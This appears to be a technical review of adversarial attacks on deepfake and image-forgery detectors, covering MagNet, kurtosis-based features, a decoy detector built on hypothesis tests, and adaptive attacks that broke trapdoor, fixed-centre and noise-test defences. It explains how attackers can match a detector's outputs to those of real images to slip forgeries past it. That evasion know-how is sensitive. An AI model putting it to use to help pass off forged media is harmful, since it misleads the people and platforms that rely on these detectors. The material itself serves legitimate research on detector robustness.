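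Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, re-tested the claim within its own threat model. They trained 32 autoencoders, computed perturbations that worked against all of them, and tried those perturbations on a defender with 16 different autoencoders. The attack succeeded on 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of small colour photos. The average l2 norm of the perturbation was 2.25 on the digits and 0.45 on the photos, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an undefended classifier.

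Keeping the weights secret achieved little because anyone can train a similar model of normal images, with similar blind spots. A forger could do much the same to attack a one-class detector, because real photos are easy to collect.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a similar defence that uses a generator instead of an autoencoder to make images more like normal ones. The attack succeeded every time and caused the repair step to enlarge the perturbation, so the "repaired" digits were further from the originals than the attacked ones had been (5.8 compared with 4.3). A learned model of normal images is itself a neural network, so it also has adversarial perturbations.

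A year later, *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that even an attacker unaware of MagNet could get past it. The attack limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels instead of their l2 norm. MagNet still stopped Carlini and Wagner's original attack when the attacker didn't adapt it, so whether MagNet appeared to work depended heavily on which off-the-shelf attack the tester chose.

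### Modelling every class

A generative classifier models each class separately and picks the class most likely to have produced the image. For forgery detection, it would learn one density for real images and another for forged ones, and compare p(x | real) × p(real) with p(x | forged) × p(forged). If both densities are very low, it can reject the image without choosing a class. In the two-feature example, it could keep the line between the two groups and still reject the forgery at (0, 6), which has a low density under both models.

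Li and colleagues published a design of this kind in 2019, and it was one of the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented. All thirteen were meant to withstand white-box attacks, which is a stronger claim than MagNet's. Tramèr and colleagues use the generative classifier to illustrate two of their general lessons, that a defence with many parts may fail because of only one or two of them, and that an attacker can often replace a difficult objective with an easier one.

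An easier objective of this sort, close to what StatAttack does, is to take an ordinary image from another class and perturb the input until the input's internal features match that image's. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many defences that try to detect perturbations. This makes sense because the target is a natural image, which the defence has to accept.

### Heavier tails

If attackers imitate only the statistics they measure, a defender might look for statistics that current attacks leave alone. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a defence that relies on kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic. Kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers of the values, after subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and one with more extreme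 values has a higher kurtosis.

The proposal applies this to the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which converts an image from pixels into frequency components. When Shahjahan and colleagues removed the visible content from real photos, mostly sensor noise remained, and its high-frequency components were close to normally distributed. Many generators enlarge images in repeated steps, which leaves regular patterns that show up as a few very large components.

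A calculation shows why kurtosis is sensitive to these. Suppose 999 in 1,000 components have a standard deviation of 1, and the last has a standard deviation of 10. The variance rises only from 1 to about 1.1, but the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 27. Shahjahan and colleagues measured an average kurtosis of 3.17 for real images and 22.4 for attacked forgeries. These averages include only images that one of their modified detectors had classified correctly, so they probably overstate how well kurtosis separates the two groups.

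They added the mean, variance, skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and kurtosis of the frequency components to five older detectors. These are still two-class detectors, but the new features are motivated by what real images look like. They then used Abdullah and colleagues' noise-free attacks, guided by a substitute model. The table shows the fall in recall (the share of forgeries caught), in per cent, with and without the new features.

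| Detector | Substitute: EfficientNet | Substitute: ViT | Substitute: CLIP-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT | 57.4 → 27.8 | 53.4 → 16.8 | 88.4 → 9.8 |
| CNN-F | 40.1 → 15.4 | 32.2 → 10.5 | 70.9 → 15.0 |
| Resynthesis | 44.6 → 23.2 | 37.4 → 16.2 | 74.0 → 24.9 |
| DE-FAKE | 26.9 → 3.6 | 28.6 → 8.5 | 40.5 → 11.6 |
| Patch-Forensics | 43.4 → 30.9 | 34.1 → 23.3 | 72.8 → 58.6 |

CNN-F is the detector by Wang's group that Carlini and Farid attacked in 2020. For DE-FAKE and Patch-Forensics, Shahjahan and colleagues use their own starting values, which differ from the published ones by up to 50 percentage points. They had not resolved this discrepancy when they submitted the paper.

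The modifications helped in every case, and the gains were often large. The accuracy of a sixth, newer detector, D³, rose from 75–86% to 91–97% across seven sets of attack images. This gain is harder to interpret because the original D³ used its published weights, while the modified version had also trained on unattacked images from Abdullah and colleagues' collection. The extra training data is unlikely to explain the whole gain, though, because versions of the modified D³ that used only lower-order statistics reached just 79–85% on one of these sets, where the full version reached 97%.

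It isn't clear that kurtosis explains the difference either. D³ extracts features from three versions of each image (the original, a copy with its patches shuffled and rotated, and the noise that remains after removing the content), and the paper describes a DCT across the three sets of features rather than on the image itself. Each kurtosis value would then come from three numbers. The kurtosis of three numbers is always 1.5 unless all three are equal, so it couldn't separate real images from forged ones. Either the code differs from the paper's description, or the improvement has another cause.

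The evidence on noise-like perturbations is limited. Shahjahan and colleagues left the RAID images out of their main evaluation because the attacks had visibly lowered their quality. When they tested the modified D³ on RAID, AP rose only from 85.7% to 87.25%. They couldn't test StatAttack, an attack designed to match the statistics of real images, because its dataset isn't public.

They ran a preliminary attack that also pushes the forgery's kurtosis towards that of real images. It reduced the recall of their modified DCT detector by about 30%. The ordinary attacks had reduced it by 9.8% to 27.8%, depending on the substitute model, and the paper doesn't state which substitute the new attack used. Controlling kurtosis might therefore have roughly tripled the loss of recall or hardly changed it. The modified detector still lost less recall than the original, which had lost 53% to 88% to attacks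 that ignored kurtosis.

Shahjahan and colleagues say that this attack needs more experiments. A stronger version may do better, because one component in a thousand accounts for nearly all the excess kurtosis in the calculation above, so an attacker who can find that component has very little to correct.

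## The decoy detector with two isolated sub-networks

A defender can also choose the statistics that will distinguish real images from forged ones, instead of searching for them in the images. In *Robust DeepFake Detection*, a master's thesis at National Cheng Kung University, Chen (2022) trained a detector to produce outputs that follow one distribution for real images and another for forgeries. A hypothesis test on the outputs then classifies the input as real or forged. Standard attacks are designed for classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, so they push the outputs in a direction largely unrelated to the test. Chen and thesis supervisor Chih-Chung Hsu published the design in a leading computer-vision journal as *Jointly Defending DeepFake Manipulation and Adversarial Attack Using Decoy Mechanism* (2023).

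The detector works in these steps:

1. Two sub-networks process the image. They are isolated, meaning that they share no layers or weights.
2. Together they produce a pair of numbers, which Chen treats as a random variable with two dimensions.
3. During training, a maximum-likelihood loss pulls the pairs towards the chosen distributions, and a margin loss keeps real and forged images apart.
4. After training, one hypothesis test decides whether the input is forged.
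5. Another decides whether someone has attacked it.

This outline comes from the abstracts of the thesis and the article and from the thesis's table of contents, which give no formulas or settings. *Adaptive Distribution Learning with Statistical Hypothesis Testing for COVID-19 CT Scan Classification* (Chen, Hsu and Wu, 2021) gives both for a closely related method. The thesis cites that paper and calls one of its own two losses adaptive distribution learning. The mathematics is therefore probably much the same, but the decoy detector may use different values.

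### Training outputs to follow a distribution

A CT scan of the chest is a stack of cross-sections called slices, much as a video is a sequence of frames. Chen and colleagues had a label for each scan but not for each slice, and many slices contain nothing relevant. Their network gives every slice a single number y. The target distribution for y is normal, with mean −1 for slices from healthy patients and +1 for slices from COVID-19 patients. Both distributions have a variance σ² of 0.2, which the team chose by trial, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.447. A value drawn from the positive distribution falls below zero only 1.3% of the time, so the two distributions barely overlap.

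The likelihood measures how well a set of outputs fits its target distributions. For one output y with target mean μ, the normal density is

f(y) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) × e^(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)).

For n independent outputs, the likelihood is the product of n such densities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log L = −(n/2) log 2π − (n/2) log σ² − (1 / (2σ²)) × [(y₁ − μ₁)² + … + (yₙ − μₙ)²].

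Training changes the outputs but leaves σ fixed, so the first two terms are constants. The last term is the sum of squared errors multiplied by a negative constant, so the likelihood is highest exactly when that sum is lowest. Suppose two outputs with target mean 1 are 0.8 and 1.4, so the sum is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. If training moves the second output to 1.2, the sum falls to 0.08 and the likelihood rises by a factor of e^(0.12/0.4), or about 1.35.

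Squared error is lowest when every output equals the mean, so maximising the equivalent likelihood would squeeze each class's outputs to a single point instead of spreading them over a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a target t for each slice at random from the class's distribution, instead of using the mean, and penalise (y − t)². They say this prevents the network from overfitting the mean.

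The random targets don't fully solve the problem. Averaged over many draws, the penalty is

(y − μ)² + σ²,

which is still smallest at y = μ, where it equals 0.2. The draws add noise to training, and the network can't memorise targets that keep changing, but nothing in the loss rewards it for producing outputs with a variance of 0.2. The actual spread depends on how differently the network responds to different images of the same class. A test that relies on the nominal variance could therefore be badly calibrated, and a careful designer would measure the spread on images held back from training.

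Squared error can also be the same for a dangerous mistake and a harmless one. For a forgery with target 1, an output of 0 lies on the decision boundary and an output of 2 is safely on the forged side, yet both have a squared error of 1. That may be why Chen added a margin loss. For an output y that should be positive, such a loss is usually max(0, m − y), where m is the margin. With m = 0.5, the loss is 0.5 for an output of 0 and zero for an output of 2. Chen's exact formula may differ. The thesis analyses the effect of the margin loss separately.

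### Turning many outputs into one verdict

To classify a whole scan, Chen and colleagues keep the middle 40% of its slices, because the top and bottom slices often show no lung tissue, and compute an output for each. They then discard as outliers any outputs more than two standard deviations from the mean. They don't specify which mean applies to a scan whose class is still unknown. If they use the means of the two target distributions, the accepted ranges are −1.89 to −0.11 and 0.11 to 1.89, and the rule discards about 4.6% of outputs that follow those distributions.

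The remaining outputs go into a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a set of numbers tends to lie above zero. The null hypothesis, which stands unless the evidence against it is strong, is that the median is zero or less, meaning that the patient is healthy. The alternative is that the median is above zero. The test works as follows:

- Ignore the signs and rank the outputs by size, giving rank 1 to the one closest to zero.
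- Add up the ranks of the positive outputs.
- Calculate how often a sum at least this large would arise if each output were equally likely to be positive or negative. This probability is the p-value.
- Reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.05.

Suppose five frames of a video have outputs 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. All five are positive, so the rank sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, the highest possible. Five outputs can have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, and only one of them gives 15, so p = 1/32 ≈ 0.031 and the verdict is "forged". With four frames, the lowest possible p-value is 1/16 ≈ 0.063, so the verdict can never be "forged", however large the outputs are.

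With five frames, the test flags a video as fake only if all five outputs are positive. If the output closest to zero is negative, the rank sum drops to 14. Two of the 32 sign combinations give 14 or more, so p = 2/32 and the video passes as real. With 16 frames, the test can reject the null hypothesis despite several negative outputs, as long as their ranks add up to 35 or less out of 136. The seven outputs closest to zero could all be negative (1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28), but not the eight closest (36).

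It is less clear how this scheme would apply to a single image. An image gives only two outputs, whose signs have four possible combinations, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/4. According to the abstracts, detection works for images as well as videos, so the decoy detector must either obtain more outputs per image or use a different test for images.

Frames without a properly detected face can also mislead the test. In *GRACE*, a later paper from the same group, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the face detector RetinaFace on 16 frames from each of 200 videos. Its confidence was 0.66 or lower for 24 of the uncompressed videos and for 51 of the same videos after heavy compression. When the team replaced 40% of the faces in a test set with background, the accuracy of a standard forgery detector fell sharply. The same proportion would be about six frames in a 16-frame signed-rank test.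 These frames do little harm if the network gives background an output near zero, because their ranks are low, but if it gives them negative outputs larger in magnitude than all the others, their ranks add up to 81 and a forged video passes as real. A video has no reliable counterpart to the middle 40% of a CT scan, so removing outliers is the main protection.

### Frames of one video are not independent

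The signed-rank test assumes that the outputs are independent and, under the null hypothesis, symmetric around zero. Neighbouring frames usually show the same face in the same light, so a network that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the next. In the extreme case of five identical frames, the outputs all have the same sign. If both signs were equally likely, all five outputs would be positive half of the time, but the test would still give p = 1/32.

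Moderate dependence between frames also makes the reported p-value much too low. If the outputs follow a normal distribution around zero and those for any two frames have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that n outputs are all positive is 1/(n + 1). For five frames that is 1/6, more than five times the reported p-value. For 16 frames it is 1/17, or 5.9%, so even 16 unanimous frames would not meet the 5% standard, and 20 would be needed.

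These calculations concern a video whose outputs centre on zero, the boundary. Outputs for real videos should centre on −1, so the detector's overall false-alarm rate could still be well below 5%. But the test can't guarantee that, because it only accounts for the chance that the sampled frames misrepresent the video, and not for errors the network makes across the whole video. An operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector on many real videos.

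The CT results show this limit as well. On 374 validation scans, the method correctly identified 98.6% of healthy patients as healthy, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the test's 5% significance level, but it found only 83.6% of the COVID-19 cases. Their other model, a transformer that compares slices with each other and uses no hypothesis test, identified 96.2% of healthy patients and found 89.7% of the COVID-19 cases. A null hypothesis of "healthy" makes false alarms rarer but lets doubtful cases pass as healthy. If the decoy detector's null hypothesis is "real", doubtful forgeries will likewise pass as real.

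In an earlier version of the paper, *Visual Transformer with Statistical Test for COVID-19 Classification*, Hsu, Chen and Wu (2021) considered the transformer more reliable than the method with the hypothesis test because the transformer takes the context of each slice into account. On separate test data, however, the method with the hypothesis test had the higher F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms), at 0.887 compared with 0.826 for the transformer and 0.67 for the dataset's baseline.

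It's hard to tell how much the new loss and the signed-rank test contributed to this. Chen and colleagues varied four components: the distribution loss, how slices were selected in training, how they were selected in testing, and the signed-rank test. The F1 score on the validation scans was 0.885 with none of them, 0.912 with the best combination of three, and 0.917 with all four. On 374 scans, the 0.005 difference between the last two is roughly two patients. The study is reasonable evidence that a network can learn this kind of output without losing accuracy, but nobody tested the network against attacks.

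### How an attack on the cross-entropy loss exposes itself

An ordinary two-class network also ends in two numbers, a score a for "real" and a score b for "forged". The softmax function converts these into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss for a forgery is then

log(1 + e^(a − b)).

Chen assumes that attackers know the network's architecture but not its loss function or how its developers trained it. An attacker who sees two outputs will probably take them for class scores and try to raise this loss by raising a and lowering b. The loss has no maximum. It is about 0.13 when a − b is −2, about 2.1 when a − b is 2, and about 10 when a − b is 10. A standard attack therefore keeps increasing a − b until the perturbation reaches its size limit.

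In the decoy detector, a and b aren't class scores. They are supposed to fall within a limited region, and a pair far from both learned distributions is a sign of tampering. Exactly what happens depends on where the distributions lie, which the two abstracts don't specify. There are two natural choices, which we can compare using means of ±1 and the variance of 0.2 from the CT paper:

- **Opposite signs.** Pairs for real images centre on (1, −1) and pairs for forgeries on (−1, 1), which looks like an ordinary classifier.
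- **Same sign.** Pairs for real images centre on (−1, −1) and pairs for forgeries on (1, 1), so both sub-networks give the same answer.

The two linear detectors from the earlier example can stand in for the sub-networks. The attack uses only the half of the pixels where their weights have different signs, because changing any other pixel moves a and b together and doesn't change the loss. Each brightness level the attacker may use then raises a by 0.98 and lowers b by 0.98.

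A simple way to detect attacks is to draw the 95% circle from the one-class example around the centre of each distribution. With a variance of 0.2, each circle has a radius of 1.09. The detector classifies a pair as real or forged if it lies in the corresponding circle, and as attacked if it lies in neither.

| Size limit | Opposite signs: outputs | Verdict | Same sign: outputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
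| No attack | (−1, 1) | Forged | (1, 1) | Forged |
| 1/255 | (−0.02, 0.02) | Attacked | (1.98, 0.02) | Attacked |
| 2/255 | (0.96, −0.96) | Real | (2.96, −0.96) | Attacked |
| 8/255 | (6.84, −6.84) | Attacked | (8.84, −6.84) | Attacked |

At 8/255, both designs catch the attack easily. With opposite signs, each output is about 13 standard deviations from the mean for real images and 17.5 from the mean for forgeries. An ordinary classifier would have classified this image as real with near certainty.

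The designs differ at 2/255. With opposite signs, the attack happens to end almost exactly at the centre of the real images, and the forgery passes. This design relies on the attack overshooting that point. It would also show one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues list, since a larger limit makes the attack less successful.

With the same sign, the attack never moves the outputs closer to those of real images. Raising a and lowering b by equal amounts leaves their average at 1, the value for a typical forgery. A test on the average would still classify the image as forged, and the growing gap between the outputs reveals the attack. The cross-entropy loss is also the same, log 2 ≈ 0.69, at the centres of both distributions, so it doesn't indicate whether a typical image is real. This version is a decoy in a much stronger sense, at least until the attacker chooses another objective.

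It also suggests a reason for isolating the sub-networks. If both outputs came from nearly the same features, they would rise and fall together, and a perturbation could hardly change the difference between them. An attacker would notice that the cross-entropy loss barely moved and would look for a different objective. With separate sub-networks, the loss rises readily, so the attack appears to be working. One perturbation can still affect both outputs, though, because nothing in the published outline suggests that the sub-networks receive different parts of the image.

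Chen says the attacks indirectly increase the power of the hypothesis test, which is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. Suppose a test flags a single output if it lies in the most extreme 5% of its expected distribution. If an attack shifts the output by one standard deviation, the test catches it only 17% of the time, compared with 85% at three standard deviations and 99.9% at five. The attacks that do the most damage to an ordinary classifier can therefore be the easiest for this test to catch.

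The CT method discards outliers, but the attack test has to treat a large number of them as evidence of an attack. If a forger perturbed every frame and the detector discarded all outputs outside the expected ranges, none would be left for the forgery test. The attack test resembles one-class detection, except that the enclosed regions lie in a space of two learned outputs and forgeries have their own region.

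### Reported results

Chen reports 100% detection accuracy under both white-box and black-box attacks. According to the Chinese abstract, this is the accuracy of detecting deepfakes, so the detector apparently classified every attacked forgery as a forgery, rather than only detecting the attack. This would fit the same-sign arrangement better than the opposite-sign one, although a detector that labels every attacked input as forged would get the same score.

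The thesis abstract describes the attacks only as common and doesn't name them or the datasets. The bibliography includes the datasets FaceForensics++, Celeb-DF and a preview of Facebook's deepfake detection dataset, and the attacks FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's. These are likely candidates for the experiments, but Chen may have cited them without using them.

A perfect score is plausible for attacks that maximise cross-entropy, given how far they can push the outputs, but it would be much weaker evidence about other attacks. The black-box result in particular depends on the type of attack. A query attack that estimates the gradient of the cross-entropy loss should overshoot in much the same way as a white-box attack. Chen may have tested an attack of this type, since the bibliography lists natural evolution strategies, which can estimate gradients this way. A transfer attack removes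 traces that fooled a substitute model, which wouldn't necessarily drive the decoy's two outputs apart. If the black-box tests used only queries, the 100% result doesn't cover transfer attacks.

Even if a detector catches all of 1,000 independent attacked forgeries, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3% if the test used only 100. A detector that flagged every input would also catch them all, so the detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate that covers both tests.

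The article's abstract contains neither the 100% figure nor the assumption that the loss function is secret. Abstracts are short, so the omission may mean nothing, but the claim in the peer-reviewed summary is noticeably more modest. In *Jointly Defending DeepFake Manipulation and Adversarial Attack Using Decoy Mechanism*, Chen and Hsu conclude that the mechanism generalises to compressed forgeries and to manipulation methods absent from training, for detecting attacks as well as forgeries. The same conclusion appears in the thesis, but neither abstract gives a figure for it.

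Compression is a hard case for this design because it can affect both tests. It removes some of the traces that separate forgeries from real images, and it may also shift the outputs of unattacked images. In the CT paper's settings, 4.6% of real images would fall outside the two-standard-deviation range. If compression moved their average output from −1 to −0.5, 19% would fall outside it, even without an attack. Good results on compressed images would therefore be significant if they included a low rate of false alarms on compressed real ones.

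Images from an unfamiliar manipulation method might produce outputs outside both distributions. The detector might then wrongly report an attack, but the forgery wouldn't pass as real. If the outputs fell among those of real images, neither test would detect the forgery.

Hsu and colleagues later called a defence based on "statistical inference on CNNs", apparently this one, an effective solution to adversarial perturbations. That assessment is one sentence in a review of earlier work by Hsu's own group. Their paper is about videos with missing or misdetected faces, so it provides no new evidence about how the decoy detector performs under attack.

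## Whether a decoy works once the attacker knows about it

Chen's case for the decoy detector rests on four premises:

1. The attacker knows the network's architecture.
2. The attacker doesn't know the loss function used in training, or the test that produces the verdict.
3. The attacker therefore tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
4. Raising that loss moves the outputs away from the region that the test accepts as real.

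Chen explicitly assumes secrecy only for the training strategy, which includes the loss and the optimiser. But the argument holds only if the test is secret too, because an attacker who knows the test can optimise against it directly. Even if optimising cross-entropy always leads away from the accepted region, the defence fails if the attacker finds a better objective.

### What stays secret once the attacker has the network

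Assuming that the attacker knows the architecture is cautious, and realistic because operators often build on published networks. But a white-box attacker needs the weights as well to compute gradients, so the assumption has to include them too. Anyone with both can run their own copy of the network and look at its outputs.

An attacker could find where the network places real and forged images by running 100 of each through it and plotting the pairs of outputs. The plot would show one cluster of real images and one of forgeries. If each output has the standard deviation of 0.447 from the CT paper, its average over the 100 images in a cluster will usually fall within 0.09 of the true centre. The attacker wouldn't know the training loss, but the network doesn't use it to classify images after training.

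Secrecy helps most when an attacker steals the weights but not the server code that runs the test. The attacker then doesn't know the cutoffs, the number of frames or the rule for outliers. These details matter for a forgery whose outputs lie near the edge of the accepted region. They matter much less for one in the middle of the cluster for real images, because any test has to accept typical real images.

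The secret also does poorly on both conditions for a legitimate secret, because the operator can't move the clusters without retraining and an attacker can find them by looking at outputs. The general design is no longer secret either. *Jointly Defending DeepFake Manipulation and Adversarial Attack Using Decoy Mechanism* appeared in 2023, and the university library released the full text of the thesis in November 2025.

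### Whether "white-box" is the right word

Under the definition that Tramèr and colleagues use, a white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and anything else the attack needs. An attacker who lacks only the training loss arguably still meets this definition, since a deployed model doesn't use the loss. But the test is part of the detector, so Chen's attacker, who doesn't know the test, has white-box access only to the network.

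In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) made a similar assumption for a decoy-like defence of image classifiers and called it a "basic white box" threat model. They also divided attackers into three types: static ones, who treat the model as undefended; skilled ones, who know what kind of defence it has; and oracles, who know every detail. Chen's 100% detection rate under white-box attack appears to be against a static attacker. The result is legitimate, but readers who see "white-box" will probably expect the attacker to know about the defence.

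### Whether the attacker will use cross-entropy

Tramèr and colleagues call cross-entropy the typical starting point for designing an attack. A forger who runs a published attack without checking the result may never try anything else, and the decoy could be useful against such a forger. A more persistent forger whose images keep getting rejected can try the obvious alternative of making the detector's outputs on the forgery match its outputs on a real photo. This requires no knowledge of the loss or the test.

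The two linear detectors from earlier show the difference. Typical forgeries are again at (1, 1) and real images at (−1, −1), the arrangement in which raising the cross-entropy loss never helped. An attacker who minimises the squared distance to (−1, −1) will change the half of the pixels where the two weights share a sign. Changing these pixels by one brightness level lowers both outputs by 0.98, so a limit of 2/255 is enough to reach (−0.96, −0.96), close to the centre for real images. The forgery then passes as real and doesn't look attacked. A larger limit doesn't make the attack overshoot, because moving past the centre would increase the distance it minimises.

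The region means the attack has to change the pixels slightly more. An attacker can fool a detector that simply picks the nearer cluster by reaching the midpoint between the clusters, which takes an average change of 1.02 brightness levels in the pixels used. Entering the circle that holds 95% of real images takes 1.25, or 23% more.

If the two clusters have opposite signs, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the attacker may be able to keep targeting class scores. Any gap between the scores from about 0.45 to 3.55 in favour of "real" puts the forgery inside the circle. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting that controls the target gap, so trying several values might be enough.

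### Whether query attacks need the loss

A query attacker who sees both outputs can estimate the gradient of any objective computed from them. If the attacker minimises the distance to a real photo's outputs instead of using cross-entropy, the decoy gives the defender no advantage, and the attacker's main problem is the number of queries needed. Using more queries can make an attack much stronger. In tests on another defence, described in Pang and colleagues' *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a query attack left 57% of images correctly classified when it estimated gradients from batches of 128 samples, but 37% with batches of 8,192, close to the 36% left by a ten-step white-box attack.

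Other query attacks use only the detector's final decision. They look for the image closest to the forgery that the detector classifies as real, so they work on the detector's actual rule and there is no false objective to divert them. Tramèr and colleagues say these attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if run for long enough.

These attacks are awkward to carry out against forgery detectors. They often start from an image with heavy random noise, but detectors tend to classify noisy faces as fake, and starting from a different real face can leave visible artefacts. An operator can also limit submissions or delay verdicts. All of these obstacles would protect an ordinary detector just as well.

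### Whether cross-entropy leads away from the accepted region

This premise has the best support. Chen's perfect detection rate suggests it held for the attacks in the thesis, though when the clusters have opposite signs, the premise depends on the attack overshooting the real images.

But that claim covers only a single objective. Real photos already occupy the accepted region, so some change to the forgery will always move it there, and security depends on how large that change has to be. Standard attacks that end up outside that region don't show the size needed. Researchers have studied it for three defences of ordinary image classifiers that share parts of the decoy's design.

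### Trapdoors

Shan and colleagues deliberately give a classifier a weakness that attackers will find before any natural one. To protect the label "cat", for example, the defender adds a faint pattern to randomly chosen training images of other things and labels them all "cat". In one version, the pattern is a 6-by-6-pixel square blended in at 10% strength. The network learns to associate the pattern with "cat". An attacker who later looks for a small change that makes the network label a dog "cat" will tend to find one that exploits this association.

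The perturbation doesn't have to look like the square, because the detector compares what happens inside the network. Let h(x) be the activations in the layer before the softmax, and let φ be their average over images that contain the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature. The detector rejects an image classified as "cat" if the cosine similarity

h(x) · φ / (‖h(x)‖ × ‖φ‖)

is above a threshold, chosen to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

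Shan and colleagues gave every label a trapdoor and detected at least 94% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate, across six standard attacks and four datasets. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points. The defence also worked well against attackers who trained a substitute model on the defended model's answers, because the substitute copied the trapdoors. The decoy detector might not share this advantage, because its verdicts come from the actual test. A substitute trained on those verdicts would learn to separate real from forged images without copying the decoy.

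Shan and colleagues also proved that an image whose activations closely resemble those of a trapdoored image is very likely to be misclassified, so an attack can fool the classifier by using the trapdoor. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every attack will use it.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, showed that attacks can evade the honeypot defence. Standard attacks had sought only misclassification, while Carlini's also tried to make the image less similar to the honeypot's signature, and worked on whichever goal the image hadn't yet met. The detector's AUC, at least 0.97 under earlier attacks, fell to 0.02 at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector caught none of the attacked images. Carlini finished the work two and a half hours after first opening the code.

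A simpler attack, which added the two goals together, had already cut the AUC to 0.46. The designers had tried an attack of exactly this form, but theirs failed, and Carlini couldn't explain why.

The defence also failed when the signature was kept secret. Carlini estimated the signature by running ordinary attacks and averaging the activations they produced. This is a problem for decoys in general, because the more reliably a decoy attracts standard attacks, the more easily an attacker can use those attacks to learn what to avoid. An attacker could run a cross-entropy attack on Chen's detector and compare the resulting outputs with the detector's outputs for real photos.

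The break was partial because Shan and colleagues then amended the defence, and Carlini didn't test the new version. The new version compares the signature with only a random sample of neurons, which the defender can change at any time, and it can use several trapdoors per label. In preliminary tests on handwritten digits, sampling 5% of the neurons cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to 40%.

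Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) overcame that improvement in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They attacked a version with random neurons on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. At a limit of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, and a 5% false-alarm rate, their attack succeeded every time, compared with the 2% success rate originally reported. Even with the threshold set to flag half of all normal images, it succeeded 93% of the time. The detector had an AUC of 0.994 against a standard one-step attack, so it still worked as its designers had claimed against an attacker who didn't know about it.

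Bryniarski and colleagues attribute many earlier attack failures to wasted perturbation. An attack that has to meet two conditions can use all of its allowed perturbation on one and never meet the other. A cross-entropy attack on the decoy is an extreme case, since it uses all of its perturbation to widen a gap between outputs, which may not help it get the verdict it needs.

### Outputs trained towards fixed centres

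Pang and colleagues changed the training loss. They fix a centre μ for each class before training, with the centres as far apart in angle as possible, and train the network's output z to minimise

½‖z − μ‖²,

where μ is the centre of the correct class. The classifier then picks the nearest centre. This is close to the decoy's presumed loss, which also penalises squared distance from a target.

On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, the network still classified 24.8% of images correctly under a 50-step attack, compared with 3.6% for one trained with cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the class scores were unusual, with the largest near 0 and the others near −200, which makes cross-entropy hard to optimise. When they replaced cross-entropy in the attack with the squared distance to the centre of each wrong class in turn, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

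Tramèr and colleagues say that Pang and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks in the original tests, but Pang and colleagues describe several that used the new loss. One of these aimed at the centre of a chosen wrong class and left accuracy at 26.6%. Trying all nine wrong classes may explain much of the later drop to 0.5%. A forger has only one wrong class to aim for, so the 0.5% figure could overstate the danger to a two-class detector. Still, Pang and colleagues' attack caused most images to be misclassified while aiming at only one wrong class.

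### A statistical test on the outputs

Roth and colleagues (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, left the classifier alone and added a test. Random noise tends to undo part of a perturbation, so the score of the original class should recover when the defender adds noise to an attacked image. If y is the predicted class and i another class, with scores z_y and z_i, the test averages

[z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [z_i(x) − z_y(x)]

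over many draws of random noise η. It flags the image if the average is too high for any i.

On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues' best network detected 99.1% of images from a standard attack, with false alarms on 0.2% of normal ones. When the attacker knew about the test, detection fell to 71.4% and false alarms rose to 4.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the test can flag an image either because its classification is unstable under noise or because the network is unusually confident in it. Standard attacks that maximise the loss make the network far too confident, much as they overshoot the decoy's accepted region. The designers' informed attacker had allowed for the noise but still sought high confidence.

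The new attack instead made the scores match those of an unperturbed image from another class. The test then caught only 17% of the attacked images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise and took more computation. When the attack also matched the scores under noise, the test caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time. Another team independently published a very similar attack.

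| Defence | Measure | Designers' figure | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoors, original version | Detector's AUC | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Trapdoors with random neurons | Attacks that succeed, at 5% false alarms | 2% | 100% |
| Fixed centres | Images still classified correctly | 24.8% | Under 0.5% |
| Test with added noise | Attacked images detected | 71.4% | 0% |

### How far this carries over to forgery detection

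The decoy detector combines a training loss much like Pang and colleagues' with a test that, like Roth and colleagues', catches outputs that look abnormal. All three precedents failed once the attack targeted what the defence checked, and an attacker could take the same approach against the decoy. This may even be easier, because the attacker has to match only two numbers per image, compared with ten class scores for the test with added noise. Carlini and Farid also needed much smaller perturbations against forgery detectors than against object classifiers, so a forger would have plenty of room to use a larger perturbation to match both numbers precisely.

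The comparison is less direct for video because a forger has to attack many frames, though perhaps not all of them. Suppose the decoy uses the CT paper's signed-rank test with "real" as the null hypothesis, and a forged video gives 16 outputs of about +1. Moving five of them to −1 is then enough for the video to pass. But compression after upload may shift the outputs, and a forger aiming for the middle of a limited region has less room for error than one who only has to cross a boundary. This could give the decoy an advantage on social media, though a forger could try to design perturbations that survive compression, as Hussain and colleagues did.

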